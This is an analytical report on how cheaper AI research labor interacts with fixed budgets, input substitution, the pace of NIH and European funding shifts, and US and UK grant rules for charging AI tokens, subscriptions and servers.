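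The price of a given level of ability can also fall while the price of the best work rises. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives agents 24 hours of experiments on one high-end chip to find a better way of compressing text. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.44 at a cost of $274, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.45 for less than half the price, at $113. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, scored 0.50 but cost $443, 62% more than Fable 5.1. Ord finds a similar pattern in what he calls moderate evidence that models that can do longer tasks generally cost more per hour. This matters for research budgets because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, people who put AI to practical use tend to choose models near the frontier.

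### What a fixed budget gains when only labor gets cheaper

Research output does not grow in proportion to the number of researcher-equivalents, because research also needs equipment, materials and experiments. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on labor and half on everything else, and the price of labor then falls 100-fold, for instance from $199,000 a year to about $2,000, while other prices stay the same.

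If labor and other inputs cannot replace each other at all, every unit of research needs as much of each as before. A unit that used to cost $1 included 50 cents of labor and 50 cents of other inputs. The labor now costs half a cent, so the unit costs 50.5 cents and the budget buys about twice as much research. Making labor free would add little more, since the other inputs would still cost 50 cents.

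Usually some replacement is possible. A researcher with more time can plan an experiment better, or run a simulation before using up expensive materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, a buyer minimizing costs raises the ratio of labor to other inputs by about σ percent. If σ is the same at all prices, the lowest cost of a unit of research, relative to its old cost, is

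P = [a p^(1−σ) + (1 − a)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here a is labor's share of costs before the change, and p is labor's new price as a fraction of the old one. A fixed budget buys 1/P times as much research as before. In the example, a is 0.5 and p is 0.01. With σ at 0.5, p^0.5 is 0.1, so the bracket equals 0.55. Squaring it gives a unit cost P of about 0.30, and output rises 3.3-fold. The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because it divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1, P approaches p^a, which is 0.1 in the example, so the gain approaches tenfold.

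| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Labor bought | Other inputs bought | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 18-fold | 1.8-fold | 9% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold | unchanged | 50% |
| 2 | 50-fold | 198-fold | down 98% | 99% |

When σ is below 1, the laboratory buys more labor at the lower price but spends less on it in total. With a budget of $1 million and σ at 0.5, its labor bill drops from $500,000 to $91,000, and it moves the savings into equipment and materials. If it then received another $100,000, it would spend only about $9,000 on labor. The budget still limits how much research the laboratory can do, mainly by limiting how many experiments it can afford.

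Extra labor also adds less to output by then. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a buyer minimizes costs and output doubles whenever all inputs double, a small percentage increase in an input raises output by that percentage times the input's share of spending. With labor at 9% of spending, 10% more labor adds only about 0.9% to output. Further price cuts don't help much. A second 100-fold fall in the price of labor would raise the total gain from 3.3-fold to 3.9-fold, and free labor would raise it to fourfold.

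A laboratory like this would probably never spend its whole budget on AI, although the growth table assumes it would. The share it spent on AI would rise while agents were taking over work from staff, then fall as agents kept getting cheaper. With σ at 0.5, each tenfold fall in price would eventually raise the AI labor it bought by only a little over threefold. If the price fell tenfold each year, the laboratory would therefore fall far short of 25-fold growth in N, even though it had plenty of money to buy more.

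The gains also depend on labor's starting share of costs. Universities spend 44% of their research money on wages and benefits, so the same price cut gives them 1.8-, 2.7- and 7.6-fold gains at elasticities of 0, 0.5 and 1. For companies, where wages, stock and temporary staff make up 66% of costs, the gains are 2.9-, 6.1- and 21-fold. These estimates are generous because they assume that all labor becomes cheap. If AI can do only half the work in the original example, the labor that becomes cheap makes up a quarter of costs, and the gains shrink to 1.3-, 1.7- and 3.2-fold. This calculation treats the remaining human work like any other input that stays expensive.

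### Can more labor make up for fewer experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and research computing, at the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They infer σ from how the firms responded to prices. If a firm minimizes its costs, it should use σ percent more computing per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. They have 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year between 2014 and 2024.

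Their two models give very different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing. In the first, research needs computing, but not experiments of any particular size. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which means that labor and computing replace each other easily. In the second, research needs experiments close in size to the firm's largest models. Those models kept growing, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Firms still devoted a growing share of their costs to experiments, as one would expect if labor couldn't replace them. The estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

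For the laboratory in the example, an elasticity of 2.58 would mean a 65-fold gain, and an elasticity of zero would mean a twofold gain. The study therefore rules out very little unless there is a reason to prefer one model. Whitfill and Wu point out that the first model has better data, but that if it were right, adding the size of training runs should not change the estimate. It does, which seems like a fairly serious problem for that model. The second model has a serious weakness too. Whitfill and Wu have no yearly figures for research computing, so they assume that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments each firm could run, which the second model needs to measure.

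The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years and data, the second model's estimate always stayed near or below zero. The first model's estimate varied more. It was 1.49 for the years from 2020 on, and 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. At 0.89, labor's share of spending would fall as labor got cheaper, and the 100-fold price cut would give about a 7.5-fold gain.

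Computing also became cheaper relative to labor in those years, while we want to know what happens when labor becomes cheaper relative to experiments. The model assumes that σ is the same whichever input becomes cheaper, and at every price. Firms have never been able to hire researchers at a hundredth of the usual cost, so we can't test that assumption with the data.

In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental computing, then compare the teams' progress. This would cost less with AI labor in place of people. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, which would be cheaper still. The paper's authors found no public data on how much AI companies spend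 on running agents for research, so it isn't possible to calculate labor's current share of costs at those companies.

METR's NanoGPT runs offer a small piece of evidence. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the agents' thinking made up the rest. If the agents kept running the same experiments, making tokens free would let the same budget pay for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since the agents had constant access to powerful machines and probably ran more experiments than they needed. Agents that had to pay for each experiment might have planned more carefully instead of running as many, which is the kind of substitution σ measures.

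All these estimates concern AI research, where the main input besides labor is computing, which keeps getting cheaper. Other fields need patients, animals, telescopes or field seasons, whose costs may not fall at all. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Northwestern University economist Jones (2026) reports that, in his research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, science and invention behave roughly like a harmonic average of their parts, in which the weakest parts matter most. In his example of a cancer project, AI does half the tasks perfectly, instantly and for free. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so progress only doubles.

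A harmonic average corresponds to σ = 0.5, for which the formula above gives a fourfold gain when labor is free. The two results differ because Jones doesn't move any money between tasks. If the project no longer needs half of its budget for the free tasks and spends that half on the remaining ones, it can do twice as much of those, and progress doubles again. A project with a fixed budget could therefore do better than Jones's example, as long as money can buy more of whatever limits its progress. Extra money may do little to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

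## How quickly can public research money be moved to AI?

A public funder can change what it pays for only as its old commitments end. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds more US university research than any other agency, new awards take about a fifth of the budget in a normal year. If only new awards changed, and laboratories spent a quarter of the money they control on AI, moving 10% of NIH's budget to AI would take nearly three years. NIH would also need most of a year to make the first of these awards.

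### From the budget vote to the laboratory

The US fiscal year starts on October 1, but Congress often passes the budget months later. President Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 budget on February 3. UCSF's *NIH Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Update and Policy Guidance* puts NIH's budget at $47.5 billion, 1% more than the year before. If that budget kept growing 1% a year and NIH gave every increase to AI without cutting anything else, AI would take more than ten years to reach 10% of NIH's budget.

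After the president signs the spending bill, the agency must wait for the White House budget office to apportion the money, which means setting how much the agency may spend and when. R&D World reported that NIH was still waiting for its money the month after the signing, and that grant awards had slowed. Congress also gives separate budgets to NIH's institutes for cancer, aging and other fields, so the agency's director cannot simply pool them. The 2026 total includes $226 million that an earlier law, the 21st Century Cures Act, reserves for particular programs.

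NIH grants to outside institutions came to $35.2 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from AAMC, the association of US medical schools. The rest of NIH's budget pays for its own laboratories, contracts, staff and buildings.

Most of the grant money goes to projects that are already running. As the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) explains, an NIH project often lasts four or five years, and the agency has usually paid for 12 months at a time. At the end of each year the project gets a "noncompeting renewal" if it is making progress. NIH is not legally required to pay for the later years, but in the past it has paid for most projects to the end.

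AAMC counts about 56,600 awards in fiscal year 2026, of which 15,680 (28%) went to projects that won a competition that year. If those 15,680 awards were of average size, they totaled about $9.8 billion. The true total may be higher because some of them included several years of money at once.

Overhead took 28% of the money NIH awarded in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIH tried to cap overhead rates at 15% in 2025, but the courts blocked the change. If overhead takes 28% of new awards too, about $7.0 billion is left for direct costs such as salaries, supplies and computing.

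| Fiscal year 2026 | $ billion | Share of NIH budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | 47.5 | 100 |
| Grants to outside institutions | 35.2 | 74 |
| New and competing awards (estimate) | 9.8 | 21 |
| Direct costs of those awards (estimate) | 7.0 | 15 |

### How long a 10% shift would take

Ten percent of NIH's budget is $4.75 billion, enough to pay for 47,500 researcher-equivalents at $100,000 each or 475,000 at $10,000. If the share spent on AI changes only in new awards and stays fixed until each grant ends, AI spending rises with each year's new awards until they have replaced all the older grants. That takes about 3.6 years at the 2026 rate.

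| AI share of direct costs in new awards | AI spending added each year ($ billion) | Years until AI takes 10% of NIH's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4.8 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 0.7 | never |

In the last row, AI spending levels off at about 5% of the budget because overhead and NIH's own laboratories stay as they are. To reach 10% of the budget, AI spending would have to make up at least 19% of the direct costs of every grant.

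The table counts time from the first new awards, which themselves take time to make. Outside scientists review each application, then an institute's advisory council considers it at one of three rounds of meetings a year. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that by September 8, 2026, the agency already had more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round. An instruction to favor AI labor issued that day would have come too late for those applicants and could first have influenced proposals for the May 2027 round, eight months later. NIH also expects to pass its record of 33,640 applications in a round, and its reviewers now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half.

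If AI spending rose rapidly, existing commitments would not become a serious obstacle until about the fifth year, when AI would also be starting to crowd out everything else. Keeping up with the 25-fold forecast requires spending to grow about 2.5-fold a year if prices fall tenfold a year. AI spending that started at 0.2% of NIH's budget, the share that universities spend on software, would reach 8% after four years and 20% after five. The fourth year's increase would use about a third of the direct costs in that year's new awards, which is hard but possible. The fifth year's increase would use four fifths, and the sixth year's would be about twice the direct costs in that year's new awards.

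NIH could go faster by taking money from projects already under way. Paying every renewal 10% less than planned would free about $2.5 billion a year, or 5% of its budget. Since 2006, NIH has let its institutes pay renewals at less than the level it had indicated when Congress has not yet passed a full budget. But it treats this as a temporary precaution, and UCSF notes that the agency generally went back to paying the full amount once the 2026 budget passed.

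Ending grants outright frees relatively little money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the health department had terminated 1,392 NIH grants by April 10, 2026. Those grants had $539 million left to spend, about 1% of NIH's yearly budget. Such terminations were rare before 2025. By a Supreme Court justice's count, NIH had ended fewer than six grants midstream in 13 years.

### Why salaries are slow to convert

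Wages and benefits make up 44% of university research spending, so a large shift to AI would have to come partly out of people's pay. In most academic laboratories, many of these people are graduate students and postdocs. A US doctorate commonly takes five or six years, longer than most grants last. A professor who admitted a student last year has in effect promised several more years of support, and usually cannot redirect that student's stipend to AI halfway through the degree.

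The natural time to move a position's wages to AI is when somebody leaves. Suppose a laboratory spends 44% of its budget on wages and its people stay five years on average, so a fifth of its positions open each year. If it filled none of them, it could move about 9% of its budget to AI annually and pass 10% early in the second year, but it would take on no new students or postdocs in that time. If it filled half of them, it would take a little over two years to reach 10%.

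Funders may not want to replace students with AI agents. Agencies pay for students partly to train future scientists, and NIH makes some grants specifically for training and career development. An agent that did a student's experiments just as well would not serve that purpose. A funder could decide that it will need fewer scientists, but that would probably take longer than deciding to buy cheaper research labor.

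Recent cuts suggest that moving money quickly would harm early-career researchers in particular. AAMC links two years of disruption at NIH to smaller research staffs and lower enrollment in graduate programs. ACT for NIH (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the agency supported 19.6% fewer early-stage investigators in fiscal year 2025 than the year before. Established scientists lost money too, but the easiest way for a laboratory to save quickly is to not hire.

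Much of the pay of permanent staff does not come from NIH or NSF, so the agencies cannot redirect it to AI. Outside medical schools, US universities generally pay professors' academic-year salaries from tuition, state funding and other university income. The agencies also have little reason to want to redirect this money, since somebody has to choose the AI agents' questions and check their answers.

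### Paying for several years at once

NIH has recently begun to pay for more of its grants in full at the start. AAMC estimates that NIH committed $2.1 billion to newly awarded research projects this way in fiscal year 2025, up from $964 million the year before. It did much of this in the last three months of the fiscal year, when it was hurrying to commit its whole budget. NIH argues, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the change means old projects will take up less of each year's money.

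At first, paying for multi-year projects up front means NIH can start fewer of them. A four-year project that costs $500,000 a year takes $2 million from this year's budget. AAMC counted 19% fewer competitive awards in fiscal year 2025, and ACT for NIH puts the drop in new competing grants at 21.8%. The success rate for research project applications fell from 19% to 13%. The new policy doesn't explain the whole drop, because scientists also submitted 13% more applications. If the number of applications had stayed the same, a one-fifth fall in awards would have brought the rate down to about 15%.

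Congress responded by limiting up-front funding in fiscal year 2026 to the 2025 amount, and NIH used $1.9 billion. The number of competitive awards recovered to within 2% of its 2024 level. The number of other awards, mostly renewals, was about 15% lower than in 2024, as one would expect after NIH prepaid some later years.

If NIH paid for every grant up front, it could eventually decide each year how to use all of its grant money, instead of 28% of it. But this would speed up a move to AI less than this suggests, because each four-year project would cost four times as much to start. NIH could start no more projects per year than before, and most laboratories would still be working from plans one to three years old. NSF, which has long paid many of its grants in full at the start, is in a similar position.

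The laboratory would gain some freedom to choose when to spend. If the price of a researcher-equivalent falls tenfold a year, $100,000 held back for two years buys a hundred times as much AI labor. Waiting also has disadvantages, and AAMC already advises institutions to make sure that up-front money will last for the whole grant.

### US agencies under the stopgap law

Congress has not passed a full budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. A stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 funds US agencies at 2026 levels through December 11, 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The law also stops the White House budget office from finishing a rewrite of federal grant rules. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) warns that this block ends the same day as the funding.

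Existing programs can continue under this law, but Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) notes that the law bars agencies from starting new ones unless Congress has made an exception. NIH or NSF would therefore normally have to wait to open a new program to buy AI labor for its grantees. A scientist can still request AI labor in an application to an existing program, but the answer may be slow because agencies tend to make new awards cautiously when they do not know their budget for the year.

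FY27 funding levels and the conditions attached to them may not be settled for some time. In November, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, described both as unsettled. If Congress passes another stopgap on the same terms, the bar on new programs will continue.

The government shut down from October 1 to November 11, 2025, and by the end of November NIH had committed only about 5% as much grant money as it had by the same point in each of the two previous years. It then caught up, according to AAMC, committing $6.6 billion in August 2026 alone, or 19% of the year's total. An agency can evidently commit money within weeks when it has enough reviewed applications ready. But the delay made planning hard for universities, which did not learn until late in the year which of their projects would be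 funded.

### Longer budgets in Europe

The British government plans its spending several years at a time, in Spending Reviews, which gives its main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a longer view of its income than annual votes would. Since June 2026 UKRI has published a timeline of the competitions it expects to hold. A British university could therefore learn of a planned move toward AI well before applications opened.

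Changing a project after the award is harder. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) explains that the funder typically pays 80% of a project's cost and the university pays the rest. If plans change during the project, the university covers the extra cost, with a few exceptions such as support for disabled staff. A team that did not budget for agents at the start would have to take the money from elsewhere in the grant or ask its university to pay.

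The European Union sets the budget for its main research program seven years at a time. Governments agreed the budget for the current program, Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, before ChatGPT existed. Officials can still change the topics of its competitions every year or two. The program is also small compared with national budgets, which provide most of Europe's public research money.

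Those budgets have grown by an average of just under 5% a year since 2015, before adjusting for inflation, according to *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years* (2026) from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Portugal Global, a Portuguese trade agency, reports from the same data that the latest increase was smaller, at 2.4%, bringing the total to €130.2 billion in 2025.

Government research budgets are shrinking across the OECD, so more money for AI would generally mean less for something else. Governments do make such shifts for purposes they consider urgent. The OECD found that defense research budgets rose 11.5% in the European Union and 17.9% in Japan in 2024, which are large increases for public budgets. But even at Japan's rate, a budget line takes more than four years to double, which is far too slow for the 25-fold forecast.

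### Two earlier surges

Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, an increase of about 15% a year. With that much new money, an agency could give 10% of its budget to a new purpose within a year without cutting anything. NIH spent the increase mainly on more and larger grants for the kinds of work it already funded. Universities built laboratories and hired scientists, many of whom would depend on NIH grants for years afterwards.

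Problems began when the growth stopped. Berg (2026), who ran one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, finds in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that applications rose fastest just after the doubling ended, probably because the many new laboratories now needed grants. The success rate dropped from above 30% to 20% or less within a couple of years, and it has stayed near that level. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, NIH's budget peaked in 2003, declined for about a decade, and then recovered almost to its 2003 level.

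A surge in AI labor would leave fewer people needing the next grant than a surge in hiring would, because a laboratory can stop buying tokens at the end of any month. It might still lead to more grant applications if agents help scientists finish more projects or write more proposals. UKRI is looking into how generative AI affects the applications it receives.

The 2009 stimulus is the better test of speed. Congress passed it that February to fight the recession, and gave NIH $10.4 billion on top of a yearly budget of about $30 billion. NIH had to commit the money by the end of September 2010, and it did. About $8.2 billion went to research outside the agency, and much of the rest to buildings and equipment. To meet the deadline, NIH funded applications that reviewers had already rated well but that it had not had the money for, and it added money to existing grants. It also held new competitions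 for two-year projects. One of these, for Challenge Grants, drew about 20,000 applications, and fewer than one in 20 succeeded.

So NIH has committed more than twice the $4.75 billion in our example in under 20 months. Adding money to existing grants would be a quick way to pay for AI labor too, because the laboratories already have projects, data and people who know what they need. But the stimulus was extra money. Without a similar increase, NIH would have to fund the additions by making fewer new awards or paying less for renewals.

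The stimulus money was also temporary. When it ran out, laboratories that had used it to hire people had to find other grants to pay them, and in 2013 automatic cuts reduced NIH's budget by a further 5%. A laboratory that had bought two years of AI labor instead would not have had those salaries to keep paying.

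## What do grant rules let researchers spend on AI?

A university with a US federal grant can generally charge AI tokens to the grant if the funded project uses them. No rule covering all federal grants bans tokens by name. But the university must judge each purchase by general rules that the government wrote with salaries, chemicals and travel in mind, and it must repay the money if an agency later disagrees. The grant usually has to pay overhead on the tokens, which can increase their cost by more than 50%.

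### The federal tests

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the common rules for federal grants, known as the Uniform Guidance. The part on costs, online as eCFR's *Cost Principles*, sets several tests that a cost must pass to be allowable.

The cost must be reasonable, meaning no more than a prudent person would have paid in the circumstances at the time. So an auditor reviewing a bill for AI tokens two years later cannot call it excessive just because prices have fallen.

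A cost must also be allocable, meaning the grant pays in proportion to the benefit the project receives. If two projects share a purchase, the university splits the cost between them. If one project's grant runs out of money, the university cannot move that project's costs to another federal grant to cover the shortfall.

Universities must also treat costs consistently. If a university pays for something through overhead, it cannot charge a grant directly for the same thing in similar circumstances, because the government would pay twice. The university must document the cost, and the cost must fall within the period the agency approved.

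If an agency finds that a cost was not allowable, the university has to refund it with interest. Under NSF's *Allowability of Costs*, the university is responsible for making sure a cost is allowable, even if it asked the agency for advice. It can protect itself by making a written agreement about a doubtful cost with an NSF grants officer beforehand. A university that does not want to do this for every bill for AI tokens has good reason to set its own cautious rule.

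### Subscriptions, tokens and servers

The cost of a general chatbot subscription is hard to divide between a grant and a researcher's other work. A biologist with a $200-a-month plan might use it to analyze data for her grant, prepare lectures and answer email, but only the data analysis benefits the grant. If she can show that about 60% of her use is for the project, the university could charge the grant $120 a month, though the paperwork may cost more than that.

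Some universities treat purchases of this kind as overhead instead. The University of Kansas' *Guidance on general purpose purchases using sponsored funds* (2023) says that office supplies and computing devices are typically overhead because they are hard to tie to one award, and that federal auditors often check such expenses. *Expense Categories to Watch*, from the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, applies the same reasoning to subscriptions. But the government may not pay for a subscription that is classed as overhead. The administrative part of a university's overhead rate is capped at 26%, so a university already at the cap recovers nothing extra when its administrative costs rise.

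Metered tokens are easier to justify, because a university can link each bill to one project. Stanford's *AI API Gateway FAQs* describes a service that gives researchers a key for sending requests to AI models and charges their use to an account they name. Stanford bills each month's use the following month and disables the key when spending reaches a limit the researcher sets. The University of Pittsburgh's *Approving Pitt AI Connect Funding* describes a similar service, in which a financial approver must accept the account and budget before any charges go through. Pittsburgh mentions grant work as a possible use of the service.

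Monthly spending limits prevent unexpected bills, but researchers would have to set them very high for teams of agents. The agents that attacked the HAWK signature scheme for Anthropic cost about $1,700 an hour, so they would have used up a $5,000 monthly limit in three hours.

The University of Georgia has almost the opposite arrangement. Its central program sells licenses for AI products but cannot supply metered access to OpenAI's models, because the university's contract with OpenAI does not allow it. According to the university's *AI License Purchasing Program FAQs*, a department that wants metered access can set up its own contract through the purchasing office. The university's Claude license also excludes the coding agent Claude Code. Researchers at Georgia can therefore easily get product licenses, which are the hardest kind of AI access to charge to a grant, but have to negotiate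 for metered access, which is the easiest to charge.

Under the consistency test, a university that gives all its researchers free tokens and recovers the cost through overhead would have to show that the circumstances differ before charging a grant directly for tokens. It could, for example, provide everyday chatbot use for free and charge projects only for long agent runs. The federal rules could permit this, because they set no universal rule for separating direct costs from overhead and let universities charge a normally indirect cost to a grant if it relates directly to that grant.

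A server is easier to account for but needs more planning, because equipment generally requires the agency's approval. A university can get that approval by including the server in its proposed budget. Once the agency has specifically authorized the purchase, the grant can pay the whole cost, even if the laboratory uses the machine for other work when the project no longer needs it. Researchers cannot use US grant money to buy equipment or services that depend substantially on telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE.

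### Iowa's rule against paying in advance

A University of Iowa memo to researchers and business officers, *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models* (Zumbach and McGuire, 2025), recommends paying for tokens as they are used, whatever the source of the money. It classifies subscriptions and bulk token purchases as prepayments and does not allow them on two types of grant fund, numbered 500 and 510. Researchers can prepay from other funds if the amount is reasonable.

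Zumbach and McGuire do not cite a particular federal rule, and none of the tests above is about prepayment. The closest requirement is that costs fall within the approved period. That is a good reason to refuse a one-year subscription two months before a grant ends, since most of the benefit would come after the grant is over. It is a weaker reason to refuse a one-month subscription mid-grant, so Iowa's rule seems stricter than the federal tests require.

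The ban on bulk purchases may cost researchers little. Suppose a laboratory uses AI labor evenly through a year in which the price falls tenfold. Buying the labor as needed would cost about 39% as much as buying the year's supply at the opening price, so a bulk discount would have to exceed 61% to save money. If the price fell only threefold, the discount would still have to exceed 39%. These figures assume that a bulk purchase fixes the price. If the laboratory buys credit in dollars instead, it can still benefit from price cuts, so Iowa's rule costs it whatever discount the provider offers.

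The ban on subscriptions probably matters more. A student who uses an agent for a few hours a day might pay several times as much at metered prices as for a subscription. The ban wouldn't raise costs for a laboratory running many agents, which has to pay metered prices anyway.

### What overhead adds

Universities negotiate their overhead rates with the government, and a large research university might charge 55%. The rate does not apply to all direct costs, and the main exception for computing is equipment. Under current federal rules, a machine generally counts as equipment if it will last more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or at least the university's own threshold if that is lower.

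| Purchase | Direct cost | Overhead at 55% | Total cost to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered tokens | $100,000 | $55,000 | $155,000 |
| A postdoc's wages and benefits | $100,000 | $55,000 | $155,000 |
| Server that counts as equipment | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Cloud computing through NSF's CloudBank | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |

The threshold can make a cheaper machine cost the grant more. At a university that uses the $10,000 figure, a $9,900 workstation costs the grant $15,345, while a $10,000 one costs $10,000.

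Overhead reduces how much AI labor a fixed sum can buy, but it does not make AI labor more expensive relative to human labor, because it applies to wages too. The earlier estimate that NSF could buy 80,000 researcher-equivalents with 10% of its budget, at $10,000 each, did not include overhead. If universities bought all the tokens and charged 55% overhead, the same money would buy about 52,000.

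That is a large loss in any one year, but falling prices would soon make up for it. If the price of a researcher-equivalent falls tenfold a year, the drop cancels a 55% surcharge in about ten weeks. If the price falls threefold a year, this takes almost five months.

Overhead gives laboratories a reason to buy servers instead of tokens, even when a server is the worse choice for the university as a whole. The university has to power, cool and maintain the server, while a token provider runs its own hardware. The laboratory also saves money only if it uses the server enough. If a server in constant use does the same work per dollar as metered tokens before overhead, then with 55% overhead on the tokens and none on the server, the server is cheaper only if it is busy more than 65% of the time.

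Some NSF competitions let researchers avoid overhead on cloud computing by using a service called CloudBank. According to Google Cloud's guide for applicants, researchers leave cloud costs out of the main budget and describe them in a separate document, with yearly estimates and a technical justification. They also add the keyword "CloudAccess" to the project summary. The money then goes through CloudBank instead of the university and carries no overhead. The guide's sample budget, for simulating brain circuits, comes to about $434,000. Overhead at 55% would have added about $239,000.

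CloudBank might help pay for AI labor, because large cloud providers also sell access to language models. But the sample covers rented machines, storage and data transfer, so applicants would need to check whether tokens qualify. They also have to request the money in the proposal, often a year or more before using it, when the price of an agent's work is hard to predict.

NSF staff cannot offer an informal exemption from overhead, because they have no authority to suggest that a scientist seek a lower rate or a waiver. NIH has tried to lower cloud prices instead, starting a program called STRIDES in 2018 to negotiate discounts with cloud providers for the researchers it funds. A discount would have to reach about 35% to save a grant as much as an exemption from 55% overhead.

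### Changing plans during a grant

Scientists wrote the budgets for most current grants before AI agents could do much research, but they do not have to wait for a new grant to buy AI labor. NSF lets universities move money between budget categories if the project needs it and the new cost is allowable, although some changes require approval. In NSF budgets, computer services are listed under "other direct costs", separate from equipment.

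NIH gives similar freedom. Its longstanding policy treats a change in one budget category as significant when it exceeds 25% of the total award, since a change that large may mean the project has changed. Moving 10% of a grant to AI tokens would normally stay well below that. But scientists cannot hand the whole project to agents, because a lead investigator needs the agency's approval to cut her own time on a federal grant by a quarter or more.

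Overhead also affects how many tokens the reallocated money can buy. If a postdoc leaves early and $100,000 of wages and benefits goes unspent, the laboratory can buy $100,000 of tokens, since both carry overhead. If it cancels a $100,000 server, which is exempt from overhead, it can buy only about $64,500 of tokens, because the other $35,500 goes to overhead. The same applies to money saved on student tuition, which is also exempt.

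The total award is much harder to change. NSF will not pay more than the amount of the award, and it does not add money when salaries or other costs rise. If agents cost more than budgeted, the laboratory has to cut something else or ask the university to pay. Some programs also limit how much a scientist can request. NIH's small exploratory grants, called R21s, have traditionally allowed $275,000 in direct costs over two years. The full amount would buy fewer than three researcher-equivalents for a year at $100,000 each, or 275 at $1,000 each.

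A laboratory that holds money back until AI labor is cheaper can wait only until the grant's end date. After that date, NSF allows payment only for commitments the university had already made, apart from some publication costs. The grant can still pay for tokens used in the last month if the bill arrives later, as it would at Stanford. But NSF tells universities not to use leftover money to buy equipment or restock supplies when the project has little time left to use them. A bulk order of tokens in the last week would probably look like restocking. Running agents heavily in the last three months would be easier to defend, provided the project needed the work.

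### UKRI and Wellcome

In Britain, UKRI may pay for specialist computer costs, depending on the funding competition, but not for basic computing equipment. A long agent run for one project seems to count as a specialist cost, while a laptop for using a chatbot is basic equipment. UKRI's general guidance does not make clear which category a general chatbot subscription falls into.

UKRI does not pay for contingency costs, so an applicant cannot ask for a reserve in case AI agents cost more than expected. The university would also have to pay its usual 20% of a £100,000 token bill, or £20,000.

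British universities usually calculate overhead from the number of researchers on a project, not as a percentage of its spending. Tokens therefore add little or no overhead to a British grant, while a postdoc adds a good deal, so AI labor is relatively cheaper for the funder. But a university that bought tokens instead of hiring would receive less overhead income and would still have most of the same costs for buildings and administration.

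Wellcome, a large British charity that funds health research, has the clearest rule for AI. According to *Costs grantholders can claim on a grant*, Wellcome pays for computing hardware, including laptops, and for software licenses and other recurring computing costs linked to the project. AI tokens billed by use for a funded project fit that description well, as would a subscription the project needed. Wellcome does not pay for a university's standard per-unit IT charges or for core infrastructure that the university should provide. For example, it will pay for electronic notebook software for each user on a project but not for the whole organization, so it would probably also refuse to help pay for a campus-wide chatbot.

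### The proposed US rewrite

In May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a major rewrite of the Uniform Guidance. Most of it concerns political priorities and control over grants. Several of the proposed changes to cost rules would affect AI labor, though none single it out.

The proposed change to subscriptions is the one most likely to confuse a grants office. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would stop grants from paying for subscriptions to business, professional, academic and technical periodicals. Memberships in professional and technical organizations would need an agency's written approval. The proposed wording for this rule does not mention software, and a chatbot is not a periodical, but a cautious office might still refuse AI subscriptions. The change could also make agents less useful for searching the literature if universities responded by canceling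 journal subscriptions.

Buying tokens would also involve more paperwork. According to *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, universities would have to include with each payment request a brief written justification describing the activities the money supports. One justification might cover a month of both salaries and tokens, so the extra work would depend on how much detail agencies wanted.

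The rewrite would also end most fixed amount awards, allowing them only where a law authorizes them. These awards pay an agreed sum for agreed work and do not require the recipient to account for its actual costs. They suit AI labor unusually well because they reward a laboratory for finding cheaper labor, which few other arrangements do. If a laboratory agrees to do a piece of work for $200,000 and agents let it finish for $50,000, current rules let it keep the other $150,000. Under an ordinary grant, it could claim only the $50,000 it spent.

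Agencies would gain more power to end a grant when they decide it is in their interest. The grant would still cover allowable costs up to the date it ends, but the university would have to make every reasonable effort to cancel its remaining commitments. A two-year computing contract or a postdoc's job is harder to cancel than purchases of metered tokens, which the university can stop at once, so the change would favor paying as you go.

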